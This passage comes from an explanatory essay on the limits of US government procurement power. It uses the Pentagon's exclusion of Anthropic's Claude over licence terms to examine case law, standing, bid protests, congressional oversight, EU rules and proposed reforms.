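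Presidential memoranda need no comment period either. One from June 2026 barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The rule applies to every vendor and addresses much of the fear behind Anthropic's exclusion.

### How far the power to buy extends

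The government's freedom to choose its suppliers comes partly from a dispute over steelworkers' pay. In 1936 Congress required companies with larger federal supply contracts to pay at least the minimum wages prevailing in their locality. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins defined the steel industry's localities so broadly that some mills would have had to match wages paid in other states, and several companies sued.

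In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), the Supreme Court threw the case out. It held that the government, like any private business, may decide "with whom it will deal" and on what terms. Congress had limited the secretary's power for the government's own benefit, so the companies had no right to enforce the limit.

Congress disagreed, and in 1952 it let companies contest these wage decisions in court. It has since required open competition for most contracts and given losing bidders a way to complain. Perkins still matters, and in Anthropic's case it helped the supplier. The Northern District of California court cited the decision to show that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's post simply by not rehiring contractors who disobeyed it.

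Presidents who want to attach a policy to every federal contract usually rely on a 1949 law that lets them set purchasing policies that serve an "economical and efficient" system. In 1978 Jimmy Carter used it against inflation, ordering companies with federal contracts above $5 million to follow limits on wage and price increases that were voluntary for everyone else. Unions sued, arguing that the order imposed the compulsory wage controls Congress had refused to allow.

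The full D.C. Circuit upheld Carter's order in AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979). It asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, and found one because slower wage and price growth would eventually make the government's purchases cheaper. The court said it was not giving the president a blank cheque, but the test is generous because almost any policy will save the government money on some theory.

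The same court set a limit in 1996, when it struck down President Clinton's order barring contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. The judges held that the order conflicted with federal labour law, applying to a president the distinction that had decided the Wisconsin and Boston Harbor cases.

The contractor vaccine mandate tested the 1949 law much harder. In September 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to require Covid-19 vaccination for their staff. The mandate covered people working from home, and employees who did no government work if they shared a building with colleagues who did. The administration reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contracts would cost less and finish sooner.

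This theory of savings is no weaker than Carter's. Yet between August 2022 and January 2023, three federal appeals courts, in Atlanta, New Orleans and Cincinnati, found the mandate probably unlawful. They read the 1949 law as a power to manage how the government buys, not to regulate the health of everyone who works for its suppliers. The New Orleans court also wanted clearer permission from Congress for a measure this broad, since federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers.

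The appeals court in San Francisco upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden revoked the order in May, the court later withdrew its ruling as moot, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. The reach of the 1949 law therefore depends on where a contractor sues.

The vaccine cases suggest that a purchasing condition has become regulation when it applies to a company's people or products outside their government work. An any-lawful-use term on a model that the Pentagon will run clearly stays within that limit, while an order to stop all trade with Anthropic exceeds it. GSA's March draft fell in between because it covered the tools contractors used to perform government contracts as well as the AI that agencies bought, but not contractors' purely private work.

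### Which decisions a court will review

A company that sues an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act usually has to identify a final agency action, which courts define using the test from Bennett v. Spear (1997). The president is not an "agency" under the act, so a plaintiff cannot use it to challenge a presidential order directly and has to wait for agencies to carry the order out.

The two instructions in Hegseth's post on X had different outcomes. Judge Lin treated the ban on private dealings as final even though Hegseth had no power to issue it, since otherwise the clearest abuses of power would be the hardest to review. She relied partly on a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed a policy on pesticide studies that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release, and by the same reasoning a post on X can bind companies too.

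Judge Lin found the post's other instruction, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a "close call". Anthropic pointed out that Hegseth had told the department to make the designation, not to consider it. The government replied that legal consequences began only with the formal decision four days later. Judge Lin did not have to settle the question, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

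Another judge may have to decide whether an announcement is reviewable before the paperwork exists. Contractors began dropping Claude within days of the post. If courts must wait for the paperwork, officials can get much of the effect they want before anyone can sue, then revise their reasons afterward. Provisional measures are even harder to challenge. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance", and Judge Lin held that this was not final. The FDIC's requests to pause crypto products were also open-ended.

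A plaintiff also needs standing, which is easy to show when an order names the plaintiff but harder when the order goes to someone else, as the social media users in *Murthy* found. But two other Supreme Court decisions help suppliers. In *Bennett*, ranchers could sue over a wildlife agency's opinion addressed to the agency that ran their irrigation project, because the opinion had a "coercive effect" on that agency. In June 2025, the Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California emissions rules that bind only carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower petrol sales.

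A developer has a good claim to standing when an official tells contractors to drop its model. A small software firm has a weaker claim when a nervous hospital stops buying from it, because a judge may not hold the government responsible for the hospital's guess about what officials want.

Section 4713 further limits who can challenge an exclusion, because only a party notified of the exclusion can petition the D.C. Circuit, and the notice goes to the excluded supplier. A contractor that built its main product around Claude might lose more than Anthropic does, yet it seems unable to petition. The trade groups whose members faced these costs took part in the case only by filing briefs.

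### Protests by losing bidders

A company that loses a contract, or thinks the terms of a competition are unlawful, can protest to the GAO, the congressional auditor. A timely protest usually stops the agency from going ahead, and the GAO rules within 100 days. It can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. The company can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can issue binding orders.

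A developer could file a protest before bidding closes, arguing that an any-lawful-use term restricts competition more than the agency's needs require. The GAO defers to agencies about their needs, so the Pentagon would probably win a protest over a targeting system. It might struggle to justify the same term for software that drafts travel policies.

But only an actual or prospective bidder can protest, and AI developers often sell to the government through an integrator. Percipient.ai, which makes image-analysis software, complained that an intelligence agency had let its prime contractor build a similar tool without properly considering commercial products, as the law requires. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, held that Percipient could not sue because it wanted to be a supplier under the contract and had never bid for the contract itself.

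Other gaps are deliberate. The Pentagon made its $200 million AI awards in 2025 through "other transaction" agreements, which most purchasing law does not cover, and the GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use one. A secretary who limits disclosure under section 3252 blocks protests altogether. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 lets agencies withhold payments from incumbents that protest, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (Howard, Regelbrugge and colleagues, 2026). Congress had a reason for this rule, since incumbents sometimes protest to keep an old contract running, but the rule also makes honest protests riskier.

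### Committees, auditors and records requests

The duty to notify congressional committees achieved little in Anthropic's case. Hegseth's letters left out the required discussion of milder measures, and Congress did not ask for it. The committees can hold hearings, but Congress can cancel the exclusion only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Officials did not have to notify Congress of the posts of 27 February.

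Committees have more leverage through the annual defence bill, which the Pentagon needs every year. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the Senate version for 2027 adds reporting duties and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Field reads both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power. The travel limits affect the officials who write the contracts more directly than a critical letter does.

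Inspectors general, the auditors inside each agency, can find out more than a committee or a plaintiff usually can. The FDIC's inspector general, for example, uncovered the pressure on the bank that dropped its payday lender. Inspectors general can publish findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to reverse a decision. They depend on the president for their jobs. Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

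Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies nominally have 20 working days to answer, but it took a lawsuit to release the crypto letters. Agencies may withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets. The act doesn't give access to contractors' files or to instructions that officials gave by phone.

### The European comparison

A 2014 European Union directive lists the grounds for excluding companies from public contracts. A public buyer must exclude a company convicted of offences such as corruption, fraud or terrorism, and may exclude one for other reasons, including serious professional misconduct, bankruptcy, or major failures on an earlier contract. Exclusion generally lasts no more than five years on the mandatory grounds and three on the optional ones, and a company can end it early by showing that it has put matters right.

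Refusing to renegotiate a licence is not on the list, so a European agency would have trouble excluding a company from unrelated competitions for that refusal. The agency could still reject a bid that fails its specification, such as one offering a model whose licence forbids the use the agency needs.

Buyers must also treat bidders equally and act proportionately, and their conditions must relate to what they are buying. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2012 to a Dutch province that wanted fair-trade coffee for its vending machines. The province could favour fair-trade coffee and tea but could not require suppliers to show that they were socially responsible businesses in general. Wisconsin's ban on labour-law violators would have raised the same objection.

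A buyer must normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing the contract, so a losing bidder can go to a review body while the decision is still easy to undo.

These protections are weaker in defence purchasing, but they still apply. A 2009 directive lets buyers exclude a company that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and buyers may use protected intelligence sources as evidence. The EU treaty also lets governments depart from the rules to protect essential security interests, but they must justify doing so. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria for having one company print its passports without holding a competition. The court accepted that passports are sensitive, but found that Austria had not shown that protecting them required avoiding a competition.

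Constantin argues that the dispute over Claude could not take the same form in Europe, because the EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems and a laboratory that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. The AI Act does exclude those systems, but procurement law would give the laboratory some further protection, at least if a ministry tried to keep it out of other contracts. Chinese companies have much less protection under procurement law, since the Court of Justice has held that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot claim equal treatment.

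### The case for discretion

Voters elect the president but not an AI company's board. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said, "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). If a system fails during an operation, commanders and the secretary will have to answer for it, but the judge who ordered them to keep using it will not. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job.

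The need for speed and secrecy supports the same conclusion. A 60-day wait is long when developers release new models every few weeks. A public explanation of why the Pentagon distrusts a product might also show an enemy which systems depend on it.

These arguments are strongest when an order only chooses a product, and they weaken the further an order goes beyond that. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. The move had taken about six months, so a 30-day exchange of letters at the start need not have slowed it. Secrecy does not rule out review either, because the D.C. Circuit can read classified evidence in private.

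### The case against it

Voters can hold officials accountable only for what they find out about. An official who phones a bank or tells buyers to avoid a chip leaves no record for voters to judge. Even in Anthropic's case, where the posts were public, the Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards.

A supplier also can't follow a rule that nobody has written. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wrote to the Pentagon in March with concerns about using a supply-chain designation in a procurement dispute, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. Nvidia and Google, which supply the Pentagon themselves, could see that a company had broken an unwritten rule but not what the rule was.

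The burden also falls on other technology firms, and TechNet argued that this had no justified connection to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. After the May hearing, where the judges asked both sides about less intrusive ways to end the relationship, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the Pentagon could have ended the quarrel through ordinary procurement channels. The government answered that Claude would then have stayed in other contractors' systems, but that doesn't explain a ban on private trade.

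### Testing the proposed reforms

In one of two direct responses Congress has considered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed in March 2026 to forbid agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the proposal 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Chairman French Hill worried about "undercutting all government authority" and said that buying for sensitive defence work will always involve uses that someone dislikes. The proposal would clearly have covered Anthropic's limit on surveillance of Americans, but less clearly the company's limit on autonomous weapons, which the military would mostly use abroad.

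The other response is more careful. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) published an amendment to the 2027 defence bill by Representative George Whitesides, also a California Democrat, in a package of amendments for its June session. It would rewrite section 3252 for domestic companies:

- The secretary would need a written recommendation, including one from the chief acquisition officer, and would have to record the evidence and the milder options considered.
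- The company would get notice, the basis for the action where security allows, and 30 days to reply.
- The Pentagon could not exclude a company for declining to waive or renegotiate a contract term.
- It would have to tell Congress that it was not acting for that reason.

The committee usually reserves such packages for amendments that both parties' leaders accept, but the final bill depends on the Senate. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version by mid-October and the Senate's armed services committee had produced another. The same House package included a proposal to refer listed Chinese military companies for possible government-wide exclusion, so members were adding protection for American suppliers while widening the bans on Chinese ones.

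Whitesides's amendment addresses almost every fault that Judge Lin found in the section 3252 designation, which she has already set aside. But the designation that still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work rests on section 4713, which the amendment does not change. A secretary who found the new section 3252 inconvenient could use section 4713 instead, and the D.C. Circuit has read that statute's definition of risk broadly.

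Other proposals deal with informal pressure. A bill that passed the House in 2023 but died in the Senate would have barred federal employees from using their authority to get platforms to censor lawful speech. Representative Harriet Hageman's Censorship Accountability Act, from the same year, would let people sue federal officials for damages over free-speech violations. The Supreme Court has refused to allow such suits without legislation. The table compares the main cases with these bills and two simpler changes: a duty to record any request that a company drop a supplier, and a right for affected contractors to sue.

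| Reform | Hegseth's ban on private dealings | Formal designations of Anthropic | Pressure on banks and app stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liccardo's ban on blacklisting | Probably covered | Covered for surveillance, doubtful for weapons | Not covered |
| Whitesides's amendment | Not covered | Section 3252 only | Not covered |
| Bar on pressing platforms to censor | Not covered | Not covered | Covers ICEBlock-style removals, not banks |
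| Damages against federal officials | Possible, if immunity does not apply | Possible only if a court finds retaliation | Possible, if the target can prove a threat |
| Written record of requests | Little effect, since the post was public | Little effect, since the findings were in writing | Most useful here |
| Right for contractors to sue | Useful | Useful | Useful to banks, though few would sue a supervisor |

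No single proposal covers every column. The largest gap is section 4713, and the obvious fix is to copy Whitesides's protections into it. The government would object that it must be able to keep a model with an unacceptable licence out of its contractors' systems, even when it has no contract with the developer. It could do that by publishing a requirement that any model inside a given military system be available for every lawful use. Claude and any other model with similar limits would fail the requirement, and contractors would know which products to check. The Pentagon could not use the requirement to punish one company, and it would not need to call a supplier a security risk for being open about its terms.
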